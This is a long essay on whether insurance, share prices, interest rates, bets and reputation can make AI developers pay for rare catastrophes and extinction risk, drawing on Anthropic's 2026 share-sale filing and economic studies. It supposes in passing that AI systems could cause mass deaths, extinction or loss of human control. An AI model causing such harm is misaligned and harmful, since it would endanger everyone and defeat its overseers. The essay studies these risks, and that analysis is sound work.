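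Insurers without a long record of losses can sometimes model the causes instead. They estimate hurricane damage from the physics of storms and the strength of buildings, and life insurers use models of how diseases spread. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers similarly test their clients' AI systems before setting a price, much as they might hire someone to try to break into a client's network. This should work fairly well for failures that occur once in a few hundred attempts. It is less promising for a disaster that requires an unusual model, a determined criminal and several failed safeguards. AI systems can also change every four months, while the physics of hurricanes stays the same.

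The most worrying models may also be the hardest for insurers to examine. In 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and exploit unknown software flaws, because it considered the model too dangerous for general release. The restriction probably made an attack less likely, but it also kept insurers from judging the risk. CSIS reports that the broker Gallagher Re concluded that insurers must now "price uncertainty rather than risk".

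### How much insurers could pay

The largest property and casualty policies, such as those for airlines, cover a few billion dollars each, according to Trout. Some companies hold several, which brings their total coverage to the low tens of billions. Trout's ceiling of $20 billion for one company is only 0.2 percent of the $10 trillion harm in the hypothetical case.

US property and casualty insurers had a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion in 2023. Surplus is what an insurer owns beyond what it expects to owe, so it is the money available for unexpected losses. If these insurers gave all of it to the victims, they would cover 11 percent of the harm and have almost nothing left to back the insurance on the country's homes and cars. Trout roughly estimates that they have promised $30 trillion to $45 trillion in total across their policies. They can promise this much because only a small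 fraction of policyholders claim in any year.

Insurers are not close to offering AI developers even $20 billion of cover. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects that if a law required frontier developers to insure against catastrophes, a few specialist insurers might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for an annual premium of 6 to 10 percent of the limit. Companies usually pay 0.05 to 0.5 percent of the limit for cyber insurance. Trout expects that the market would not supply catastrophe cover much above $500 million.

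The cost of capital could explain a price of 6 to 10 percent of the limit for a 1-in-1,000 risk, even though the expected loss is only 0.1 percent. An insurer that set aside the full limit at a cost of 8 percent would charge 8.1 percent. Insurers may also believe that the risk is higher, or add a large margin because they do not know how high it is.

The low limits on cover weaken the incentive for safety as well as reducing compensation. Suppose a safety measure costs $2 billion a year and would halve a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of catastrophe. Even if a developer could buy the full $20 billion of cover from an insurer that knew the odds exactly and rewarded care, the measure would cut the insurer's expected loss by only $10 million a year. The insurer could not justify a larger discount than that. The insurer could refuse to cover a developer that skipped the measure, but the developer would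 hardly spend $2 billion a year to keep $20 billion of cover against such an unlikely event.

The containment system that would cut the deaths from a million to 200,000 would save this insurer nothing, because the claim would still exceed its limit. Full insurance would reward installing that system with a premium cut of almost $650 billion a year, because the insurer would need only $2 trillion of capital, but nobody can supply full insurance.

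### What developers can buy in 2026

Until recently, many ordinary business policies covered losses from AI because nothing in them mentioned it. Lawyers call this "silent AI", and insurers have started to remove it. In 2025 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard wording that most US general liability insurers build on, produced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three versions. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation that arise from generative AI. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed even broader wording that bars any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff's accusation alone might remove the cover.

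More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, by CSIS's count, and state regulators have approved most of the requests. In July the Insurance Services Office confirmed that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents. Nobody yet knows how many companies will lose cover. AIG obtained the right to use an exclusion but said it had no plans to do so, and a lawyer interviewed by Jergler expected the pattern to become clear only as policies came up for renewal. Exclusions may also be hard to enforce. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026) notes that after a cyberattack it can be difficult to prove whether AI played any part.

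The new exclusions reduce coverage for catastrophes less than they seem to. Trout thinks it almost certain that existing policies already exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. These policies also cap what the insurer will pay for a single error. He concludes that the economy was largely uninsured against AI catastrophes before insurers began their recent retreat.

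Frontier developers cannot buy enough cover even for the lawsuits they already face. OpenAI had up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks in 2025, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by CSIS, although the figure is disputed (Semafor, *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims*, 2025). The reported amount is a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in its copyright settlement. Anthropic's insurance did not cover that settlement in full, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Both companies have considered setting aside investors' money for future claims. They have also reportedly looked at creating a captive, which is a subsidiary that insures its parent. Unless a captive buys reinsurance, it adds no outside money, so the parent can pay for no more harm than before.

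Some insurers now explicitly cover AI risks. Munich Re has sold policies since 2018 that pay out if a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level. Armilla offers up to $25 million per client for errors such as fabricated answers, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, offers up to $50 million. In June 2026 the insurer CFC added AI cover to seven of its product lines. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which 60 percent of business leaders said they had slowed their use of AI for fear of errors, so these products meet a need. But they are for companies whose chatbot gives a customer bad advice, and the highest limit would pay for five deaths at $10 million each.

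Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found that insurers were covering some types of AI risk and excluding others. They place the failure of a widely shared model outside conventional private insurance, and call it the one really new problem among the hardest cases. Because they relied largely on insurers' public descriptions, their comparison probably overstates what the policies would pay. Even Trout and colleagues, who want insurers to cover much more AI risk, advise insurers to exclude losses from the failure of an outside model provider for now.

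When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned in its filing that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have enough capacity for a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It added that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, so the statement is not an actuary's estimate. If anything, it understates the problem, because the hypothetical catastrophe would cost nine times the entire surplus of US property and casualty insurers.

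### Terrorism and pandemics

Before September 11, 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks caused about $80 billion of damage and cost insurers $32.5 billion, making them the most expensive event in insurance history at the time. Insurers and reinsurers quickly excluded terrorism or raised their prices. Trout reports that the premium for each dollar of cover at O'Hare Airport in Chicago rose more than 275-fold. Trout and colleagues write that the lack of cover halted construction projects and grounded aircraft.

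The US government responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, under which it shares the largest losses with insurers. Similarly, after the Provisional IRA bombed the City of London in 1992 and 1993, reinsurers stopped covering terrorism there, and the British government helped set up a mutual reinsurer, Pool Re, to keep the area insurable.

The market came back in both countries, so insurers can return to a risk they have fled. The cases are less encouraging about safety. Before the attacks, when a price might have given airlines and landlords a reason to take more precautions, insurers charged nothing for the risk. When they finally noticed it, many refused to set a price. Silent AI cover puts insurers in a rather similar position today, although they have had more warning. The invented catastrophe would also cost well over a hundred times as much as the loss that drove them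 out in 2001, even after adjusting for inflation.

Life insurers had long included pandemics in their models and came through COVID-19 fairly well. Business interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and took heavy losses. Some thought their policies excluded pandemics, then lost in court. Lockdowns shut businesses everywhere at once, so premiums from one region could not pay for closures in another. Governments ended up supporting companies with grants, loans and wage subsidies.

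Trout argues from these cases that insurers price a risk competently once they have recognized it, even with little data, and that their worst failures come from risks they never considered. Governments and investors did not foresee September 11 or the lockdowns either. AI catastrophes are at least partly recognized, since researchers, developers and legislators have already described several. This is a good reason to expect better prices for moderate AI disasters. But the life insurers succeeded with COVID-19 partly because they knew roughly what a severe pandemic would cost them and could afford a loss of that size.

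### Does "uninsurable" only mean "too expensive for now"?

Insurers have often refused to cover a risk and later made money from covering it. Trout notes that "insurability" is highly subjective and depends heavily on insurers' appetite for risk. Trout and colleagues think that AI cover in the billions of dollars is achievable by 2030 if insurers share incident records, agree on standards and build better models of linked losses. Large companies already buy billions of dollars of cover for other risks. Many of these authors work in insurance and would benefit from such a market, but their forecast is reasonable for failures that happen often enough to study.

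The forecast is optimistic about most AI losses, but it does not extend to biological weapons, the collapse of critical infrastructure or the loss of control over AI. The paper accepts that the ordinary market will not cover these worst losses and proposes new institutions for them, including a mutual insurer owned by the developers, catastrophe bonds and government support.

The world's investors own much more than $10 trillion, and enough of them might insure a loss of that size if the return were high enough. But the developer would have to pay that return. The premium of $810 billion a year would use up the value of a $1.75 trillion company in a little over two years. If investors accepted a return of 1 percent a year instead of 8, the premium would still be $110 billion, or 11 times the expected loss.

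Better information would not close the gap between the premium and the expected loss either. If insurers became certain that the yearly chance of the loss was 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the expected loss would fall from $10 billion to $1 billion. They would still have to set aside $10 trillion to cover the loss, so with capital costing 8 percent a year, the premium would fall only from $810 billion to $801 billion.

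## Why no one can be paid for extinction

A premium of $801 billion a year is absurdly high, but the families of a million victims could at least collect a payout. Extinction would kill both the people who would receive the payout and the people who would pay it.

### A policy with no claimants

Suppose an insurer with unlimited capital and exact knowledge of the odds offered a developer a policy that would pay $80 quadrillion if its model killed everyone, or $10 million for each of the roughly 8 billion people alive. The developer would not want the policy. Companies buy liability insurance because victims may sue them, but after extinction neither the victims nor their heirs would be alive to sue or to use the money.

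The insurer could give away a policy against extinction because it would never have to pay a claim, whether the chance of extinction was one in a million or one in two. It also would not need to hold the capital that made cover for a million deaths so expensive. But the premium was supposed to make the developer careful, and an insurer cannot reward safety with a discount on a free policy. If it tried to charge anyway, a rival could sell the same worthless policy for less.

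Anyone who wants to charge for extinction risk has to collect the money while people are still alive, as Weil hopes courts will do through damages for smaller accidents. Someone with the power to impose such a charge would have to do so, because no buyer and seller would agree to it on their own.

### What extinction risk does to share prices

Like insurers, investors would struggle to price extinction. A company's shares should lose value as soon as investors think extinction has become more likely, because extinction would end the company's profits. But everything else investors could buy would lose value too.

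Let *V* be what a share would be worth if humanity were sure to survive. If there is a chance *q* that extinction comes before the profits do, the share is worth *(1 – q)V*. Suppose one developer's new system raises *q* from zero to *Δq*. The developer's shares fall from *V* to *(1 – Δq)V*, and a supermarket's shares and a government bond lose value by the same factor. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) shows more generally that, if a payment after extinction is worth nothing to anyone, the chance of extinction cancels out of the price ratio of any two assets that pay on the same date.

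If *Δq* is 0.1 percent, a $100 share in the developer falls to $99.90, and so does a $100 share in the supermarket. An investor who sells one to buy the other gains nothing and is just as likely to die. A fund manager who compares the developer with the market index will not see the developer lagging. If the dangerous system also adds 1 percent to the developer's expected profits, its share rises to about $100.90, and investors who refused to hold it earn less than those who did.

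The invented catastrophe would ruin the developer but leave the supermarket in business, so investors could avoid losses by selling the developer's shares. Those sales would lower the developer's share price relative to others and make it more expensive for the developer to raise money. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) draw the same distinction in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. Economists have long studied "rare disasters", which hurt shares more than bonds, but extinction would make the return on both minus 100 percent.

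The cancellation is exact only for payments that arrive at the same time. A company that expects most of its profits in the 2040s has more to lose than one that will pay them out next year, because there is more time for extinction to happen before the profits arrive. Most AI developers expect their profits late, but so do young drug companies and owners of newly planted forests. Investors would discount all of them for the delay, regardless of which one was creating the danger.

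An extra 0.1 percent chance of extinction costs the owners of a risky developer worth $1.75 trillion an expected $1.75 billion. Markets therefore provide some discipline even here, contrary to the strong form of the argument. But the expected loss of life, valued at $10 million per life, is about $80 trillion.

| | Invented catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.1 percent | 0.1 percent |
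| Harm to people now alive | $10 trillion | $80 quadrillion |
| Expected harm | $10 billion | $80 trillion |
| Expected loss to the owners of a $1.75 trillion developer | $1.75 billion | $1.75 billion |
| Owners' loss as a share of the expected harm | About 1 dollar in 6 | About 1 dollar in 46,000 |
| Can investors avoid the loss by buying other shares? | Yes | No |
| Would a richer payer help? | Yes | No |

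Even if a single $2 billion payment would remove the entire 0.1 percent risk, the owners would be $250 million worse off for making it.

Shareholders would also lose their lives. At $10 million a life, a 0.1 percent chance of death is an expected loss of $10,000 per person. But people bear this loss whether or not they own shares, so it gives them no reason to pay less for a share. It may give shareholders a reason to vote for caution or argue for it at meetings. Large pension funds have a further reason, because they own a little of almost everything. A fund with $1 trillion spread across the market would expect to lose $1 billion from this one developer's decision, however little of the developer it owned. The fund could try to reduce that loss by putting pressure on the company's managers, but not by selling its shares.

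The $80 trillion covers only people alive now. If extinction prevented 100 million births a year for the next 1,000 years, it would prevent 100 billion lives, about 12 times the present population. Philosophers disagree about whether preventing a life is a loss to anyone, but either way, people who have not been born cannot sue, buy insurance or hold shares. Their interests affect prices only to the extent that living investors want to leave them something.

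### Would interest rates reveal the danger?

A skeptic might reply that if extinction were at all likely, investors with billions of dollars at stake would have noticed, and some price would reflect it. Chow and colleagues think the price to check is the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus inflation. People who expect to die soon have little reason to save. If many people expected this, borrowers would have to offer more interest to attract savings.

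Their starting point is a standard formula called the Ramsey rule:

*r = ρ + g/σ*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is how strongly people prefer spending now to spending later, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *σ* measures how willing people are to shift spending between years. If *ρ* is 1 percent and *σ* is 1, growth of 1 percent a year gives an interest rate of 2 percent. If AI raised growth to 30 percent, the rate would be 31 percent, because people who expect to be far richer have little reason to save. Extinction risk raises *ρ*. A 1 percent yearly risk adds about one percentage point to the interest rate, to compensate savers for the chance that they will not live to spend the money.

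A coming boom and a coming extinction would therefore both push interest rates up, but they would move share prices in opposite directions. In their original essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from low real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years that either AI this powerful was a long way off or investors were making a huge mistake. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75 percent, the highest in 20 or 25 years but not unusual historically. He took this as evidence against explosive growth any time soon, though he admitted that growth of 5 percent would be hard to detect.

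A fairly large extinction risk would also be hard to detect in interest rates if it were spread over decades. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, as Nolan reports. Spread evenly over 30 years, that is a yearly risk of 0.35 to 0.95 percent, which would add less than one percentage point to the 30-year rate. Halperin says that long-term rates have risen by three or four points since the depths of the COVID-19 pandemic, probably because of monetary policy and inflation. A 25 percent risk concentrated in the next five years would add more than five points to five-year rates, which would be easy to detect. Interest rates are therefore decent evidence that investors do not expect imminent extinction, but weak evidence about risks spread over a longer period.

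Even this depends on people saving less when they expect to die. Chow and colleagues cite some evidence that individuals do. People in Malawi saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives, and people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. The evidence is thinner for dangers that everyone shares. Across 19 countries in the 1980s, national saving tended to be lower where more people feared nuclear war, but the countries differed in many other ways.

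Andrews and Farboodi tried a more direct test. They measured how yields on US government bonds, the returns investors get for holding them, changed around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They compared these changes with those around randomly chosen dates in the same years. If investors had read the releases as signs of an economic boom or a catastrophe, yields should have risen. Long-term yields fell instead, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. Most of the fall came around 17 of the releases, when forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction site, also moved their expected date for general AI earlier.

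The fall in the three weeks on either side of a release is larger than chance would readily produce, though the evidence is weaker over six weeks. How to interpret the fall is much less clear. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average release either lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or cut the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. An extreme outcome means extinction or such abundance that money stops mattering. It would be strange if faster progress had convinced investors that both extinction and abundance were less likely. Andrews and Farboodi also compared ordinary and inflation-protected bonds that pay on the same date. The chance of extinction cancels out of the ratio of their prices, yet the ratio moved, so changing fears of extinction cannot be the whole explanation.

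Other economists have suggested that yields could fall even if investors expect AI to succeed. Caleb Maresca's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) models an economy in which AI raises growth from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate drops to almost zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that this can happen because the gains go to owners of risky assets, while buyers of safe bonds may expect to become poorer. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron, suggests that faster growth might make the US government's debts easier to repay, and its bonds therefore safer. But Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the price of insurance against a US default. Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fall around releases of models that the developer keeps to itself but rise around releases of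 models that anyone can download. Bond investors evidently pay attention to AI, but we cannot tell from their trades whether they fear it.

Suppose lenders did fear extinction, and a yearly risk of 0.1 percent raised interest rates by 0.1 percentage points. KSL's *Anthropic surges after biggest IPO on record* reports that Anthropic had $6.2 billion of debt before its share sale. Borrowing that much at the higher rate would add $6.2 million a year in interest. A hospital that borrowed the same amount would pay the same extra interest, though it had done nothing to endanger anyone. The extra interest isn't really a charge for the risk even when the developer pays it, because it only compensates lenders for the chance that extinction prevents repayment. The developer would escape its debt in that same event, so on average it pays no more than before.

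### Bets on the end of the world

A pessimist who bets on extinction and wins cannot collect. Caplan (2017) describes a bet that avoids this problem, made between the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that AI will kill everyone. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at the start, so Yudkowsky could spend the money before any extinction. If AI has not ended the world by January 1, 2030, Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation.

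The bet amounts to a 13-year loan from Caplan to Yudkowsky at about 5.5 percent a year above inflation. Someone who could not borrow elsewhere, and was otherwise happy to wait for money, would accept it only if they put the chance of doom at 50 percent or more. But extinction would cancel every other debt too. If Yudkowsky could have borrowed from a bank at 4 percent above inflation, the bank's loan was the better deal however likely he thought doom was. The bet was a good deal for Caplan if his other savings would earn less than 5.5 percent above inflation, since those would also be worthless after extinction. The chance of extinction affects how much a person should spend now instead of saving, but not whether one loan is better than another, just as it does not affect the choice between two shares.

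Caplan has since made a second bet, with Greg Colbourn, who is very worried about AI. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan 2026) reports that Caplan paid Colbourn $250 and will get back $500, plus inflation, if the world is still here at the start of 2030. That would be a return of at least 19 percent a year for just under four years. Colbourn's willingness to pay so much suggests real conviction, or perhaps a wish to draw attention to the danger. Caplan adds that he has never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the time left, and thinks they would if they took their own view seriously. But someone who seriously believes the chance of doom is 25 percent still expects a 75 percent chance of having to live with the debts.

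Colbourn also took the pessimist's side of a larger bet that runs to the end of 2027, described in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. He thought general AI would arrive within five years and put the chance of doom at about 90 percent if it did. His opponent put the risk of extinction at 1 in 10 million a year and wanted the winnings to go to animal charities. Two people this far apart could have agreed on many different terms, so readers can infer little from the ones they chose about how likely either of them thinks extinction is.

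A bet with public terms puts someone's name and money behind a claim. But the money passes between an optimist and a pessimist, and no developer pays more when its new model strengthens the pessimist's case. A developer could even take Caplan's side, betting that humanity will survive, and would profit if it did.

### Anthropic's warning and its share sale

In October 2026, Anthropic told investors that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers did not put appropriate safeguards in place (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). In the same filing, it questioned whether insurers could cover a catastrophe. The warning appeared in a long section on things that could hurt the company's reputation, business and finances. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing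 spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing assesses how AI could harm Anthropic's shareholders but not how it could harm everyone else. That is roughly the purpose of a prospectus, so the filing presents even human extinction as a financial risk to investors.

Investors bought the shares anyway. Anthropic had first suggested a price of $70 to $78, but sold them on November 19 at $83. They closed that day at $97.17, which gave the company its $1.75 trillion value. Perhaps most investors did not believe the warning. In September, Peck (2026) had reported in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* that the possibility of an apocalypse was, if anything, making investors more optimistic about AI companies.

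The price is also consistent with considerable fear of extinction. An investor who saw no risk of extinction would pay $1.75 trillion for a company worth $1.75 trillion. One who accepted Amodei's upper figure of 25 percent would pay the same for a company that would be worth $2.33 trillion if humanity survived. Nobody can infer both the risk and the company's value from one price. The two may well rise together, because a model powerful enough to be very dangerous could probably also be very profitable. Chow and colleagues add that a government might seize the profits of such a company, and that faster growth would raise the interest rate at which investors discount them. Both would lower the price for reasons unrelated to extinction. Even an investor who took the 25 percent seriously had no reason to buy supermarket shares instead, because extinction would make those worthless too.

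A sudden change in price might have revealed more, but Anthropic's shares had no public market price before the sale, and the warning was not new. In September a researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from the company, accusing both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" (Huamani, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, 2026). One of his colleagues then put the odds of extinction from AI at more than 10 percent (Semafor, *How do you price the end of the world?*, 2026). Investors also had other concerns in November. Nvidia's chief executive had just left abruptly amid a possible spying scandal, Congress seemed likely to regulate AI companies more strictly, and many people suspected a bubble. Any of these could have explained a fall in the shares on their first day.

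On the day of the sale, Amodei compared AI development to a car that could go 200 miles an hour, and said Anthropic was choosing to drive at 90 while it worked out how to drive safely. If the company really is holding back that much, it is doing so for reasons other than its share price.

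## Why reputation punishes familiar failures more than rare disasters

A company might also take care in order to protect its good name. Businesses often deliver better quality than courts would force them to, because customers who feel cheated take their money elsewhere. But the threat of losing customers does little to prevent a disaster that will probably never happen and would mostly kill people who aren't customers.

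### When a good name is worth protecting

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked whether customers could get good quality if no court enforced any promise. They assumed that managers cared only about money. A company could promise high quality, deliver something cheaper and keep the difference, but only once, because every buyer would then know and never trust it again.

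A company in this position keeps its promises only if the future profit it would lose is worth more than the one-time gain from cheating. If it earns an extra *π* a year from customers who trust it, *r* is the interest rate and *G* is the gain from cheating, the condition is roughly:

*π/r > G*

Suppose a developer earns $100 million a year from a coding assistant, beyond what it needs to stay in business. It could save $300 million by secretly switching its customers to a cheaper, less reliable model until they noticed. At an interest rate of 5 percent, its future profits are worth $2 billion today, so the developer keeps the good model. If competition cut the profit to $10 million a year, those future profits would be worth only $200 million, and the developer would cheat.

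Competition does damage here by driving prices down to cost, though economists usually praise it for that. A company that sells at cost earns nothing extra from being trusted, so it always cheats, even if buyers tell each other everything. Klein and Leffler conclude that buyers must pay a little more for quality they cannot check, and they call the extra "protection money". They credit the idea to Adam Smith, who noticed that goldsmiths earned more than equally skilled workers because customers had to trust them with precious metals. Some evidence links thin profits to poor safety. Trout cites studies in which companies with low margins had less safe products or more injuries at work, though a tight budget could also explain that.

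The threat of losing customers protects people only if bad quality hurts the buyers, they can see it, and they have future purchases to withhold. A chatbot that invents facts meets all three conditions, but a hypothetical AI catastrophe meets none of them very well.

### Why rare harm to strangers escapes

The $2 billion safety measure prevents $5 billion of expected harm a year, or about 63 cents for each of the world's 8 billion people. A customer who thought only of their own safety would pay at most that much extra per year for the safer model, so even a developer with a billion paying customers could raise only $625 million a year this way. It would probably raise much less, because customers can avoid a dirty restaurant's food by eating elsewhere, but they can still die in a catastrophe caused by an AI developer they have left.

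Customers would also struggle to tell which developer was careful because, like insurers, they can learn little from years without a catastrophe. A customer who initially thought there was a 50 percent chance that a developer had bought the measure should raise that estimate to only about 50.1 percent after ten such years.

Klein and Leffler assume that cheating always comes to light. Suppose instead that customers learn of the missing measure only if a catastrophe happens. For the $1.75 trillion developer, skipping it would then cost an expected $875 million a year in lost reputation, the same as lawsuits would under strict liability. The two do not add up to $1.75 billion, because if damages have already bankrupted the company, its owners have nothing more to lose when customers leave. Reputation could still matter a great deal if the lawsuits failed, for instance because nobody could prove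 which model the terrorists had used, but then customers might not know whom to blame either.

A company that may not survive has even less reason to protect its reputation. Klein and Leffler point out in a footnote that if everyone knows when a company will close, no price is high enough to keep it honest in its last year. Buyers who foresee this will not trust it the year before, and so on back to the start. Reputation can still keep a company honest if nobody knows the closing date, but a company that expects to close soon has little to lose. A start-up that discounted future profits at 50 percent a year, because it might easily run out of money, would value the $100 million coding business at $200 million and take the $300 million.

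### What polluters and fraudsters lost

Customers might care about strangers more than these sums assume. If they do, a company that pollutes a river should lose more than the fine. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, looked for this extra loss in 478 violations between 1980 and 2000. They measured how far each company's share price departed from its expected path over the two days around the first press report, then compared the loss with the company's legal costs. If a company's value falls by $100 million and its legal costs are $80 million, the remaining $20 million is the reputational penalty, which represents the business investors expect the company to lose because people now think worse of it.

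Karpoff and colleagues found little evidence of a reputational loss beyond the legal costs. The asset manager Mirova's summary of their paper reports that shares fell by 1.69 percent on average when the press first reported an allegation. In the 148 cases with documented fines, the fine or damage award averaged $13.2 million, and the cost of cleanup or legal compliance averaged $93.6 million. These costs averaged 2.26 percent of a company's market value, while the average loss in share value was 0.62 percent. Excluding cases that the press first reported at settlement, the reputational part was about a fifth of the loss, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Shares fell further when the eventual fine was larger, but the kind of harm made no clear difference, so investors seem to have reacted more to the legal costs than to the harm itself.

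Companies that lie in their accounts fare much worse. *Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) uses a similar method and attributes 66.6 percent of the fall in value to lost reputation. This reputational loss is more than 7.5 times the legal penalty. The victims of fraud are often people who deal with the company. A supplier who learns that a company deceived its investors may doubt that its orders are genuine and ask for payment in advance. Air crashes also hurt customers, and Trout notes that demand for flying drops after fatal crashes.

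Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the old pollution study with newer data and again found no significant reputational penalty on average. Share prices fell by less than before. Legal penalties had grown in dollars but shrunk relative to the value of the companies that paid them. These results don't support Mirova's suggestion that social media and the growth of sustainable investing may have made customers and investors less forgiving since 2000.

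Flammer (2013) seems to find the opposite. In a study of all publicly traded US companies from 1980 to 2009, share prices fell significantly after news of environmentally irresponsible behavior and rose after news of responsible behavior. The falls fit the other studies, because investors who expect a fine will sell whether or not customers care. The rises are harder to explain by expected fines, and suggest that some companies do gain from good environmental behavior, at least when newspapers report it.

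None of these violations killed anywhere near a million people. A catastrophe on that scale would surely ruin the developer's reputation, regardless of what happened to polluters in the 1980s. The evidence is more useful for judging what a developer would lose if outsiders caught it neglecting strangers' safety before anyone died. Polluters lost little beyond their legal costs even after doing visible harm, so a developer that has only raised the odds of a disaster would probably lose even less.

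### Competing for customers

Competition should make AI products more reliable in everyday use. Customers can check how often each model makes things up, and reviewers publish models' coding mistakes. Trout argues that a developer that solved unreliability would gain a large advantage, because the problem keeps banks and other cautious clients from using AI in their most important work. If customers can switch easily between similar products, developers might even spend more on this kind of safety than is efficient to win each other's customers.

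Developers get no similar reward for work on rare disasters. As evidence that they neglect it, Trout cites news stories from 2024 and 2025 about companies that rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after releasing the model. OpenAI also disbanded its team for controlling future AI systems more capable than people. In a survey of machine learning researchers, 70 percent wanted the field to give safety research more priority. When the survey's examples of safety research included common problems such as biased decisions, the same share wanted more priority, but fewer answered "much more". Trout infers that the rare, severe risks are the most neglected. The survey is decent evidence of researchers' beliefs, but it did not measure company spending.

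A developer can also lose customers by putting safety first. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it might delay, restrict or cancel a model that needed more testing, and that this could hurt its competitive position and customer relationships. If a delay let a rival take business worth 1 percent of a $1.75 trillion developer's value, the developer would lose $17.5 billion. The safety measure in the invented case would take 20 years to save the developer's owners that much, even before subtracting its cost of $2 billion a year.

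Some people inside and around the industry describe the same pressure. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, had joined because of its reputation for safety. The State of AI reports that he called the safety work there sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's prospectus to mean that it will not slow down unless the whole industry does. Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it used AI to speed up its own AI research. In Mowshowitz's view, the prospectus plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company may want to look less responsible to investors than it does to customers.

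Even a principled refusal can drive customers away. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, because the company would not let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. Anthropic had objected to mass surveillance of Americans and to fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labeled the company a risk to its supply chain. Nolan reports that courts have so far disagreed about whether the label is lawful, and that Anthropic thinks it could suffer "significant reputational harm" however the case ends. Other customers might delay purchases or demand more protection in their contracts. The refusal may also have impressed some customers, but nobody has published a figure for any business it won.

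The managers in Klein and Leffler's model would give in to such pressure because they care only about money, but real managers may not. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects. Its directors can therefore justify spending more on safety than the company will recover from customers. They still have to keep up with rivals whose directors may weigh those interests differently.

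### Three Mile Island and the industry's shared name

A developer's reputation also depends on what other developers do. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania suffered the worst accident in the history of American commercial nuclear power, though by most accounts it killed nobody. Wallace (2011), in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*, reports that companies then canceled 100 planned plants and that no company received a new license for 32 years. Companies abandon plants for many reasons, so the accident may not explain all 100 cancellations, but the damage clearly spread beyond the plant's owner. After the accident at Fukushima in 2011, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years, and voters as far away as Germany and Switzerland turned against nuclear power.

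Anthropic warns of something similar in its prospectus, which states that a serious incident at any frontier AI developer "could trigger broad reputational damage to the AI industry", followed by a public backlash and sweeping regulation (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). This gives each developer a reason to want its rivals to be careful, but much less reason to be careful itself, because most of the damage from its own mistakes would fall on the others. Klein and Leffler mention the same problem among companies whose products buyers cannot tell apart.

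Suppose five developers are each worth $1 trillion, and each creates its own 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of the hypothetical catastrophe. If any one of them caused it, governments would ban the technology and all five companies would become worthless. Each can spend $2 billion on the measure that halves its own risk, then another $2 billion on a second measure that halves it again.

| Yearly benefit when one developer adopts a measure | To that developer | To all five developers | To society |
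|---|---|---|---|
| First measure | $500 million | $2.5 billion | $5 billion |
| Second measure | $250 million | $1.25 billion | $2.5 billion |

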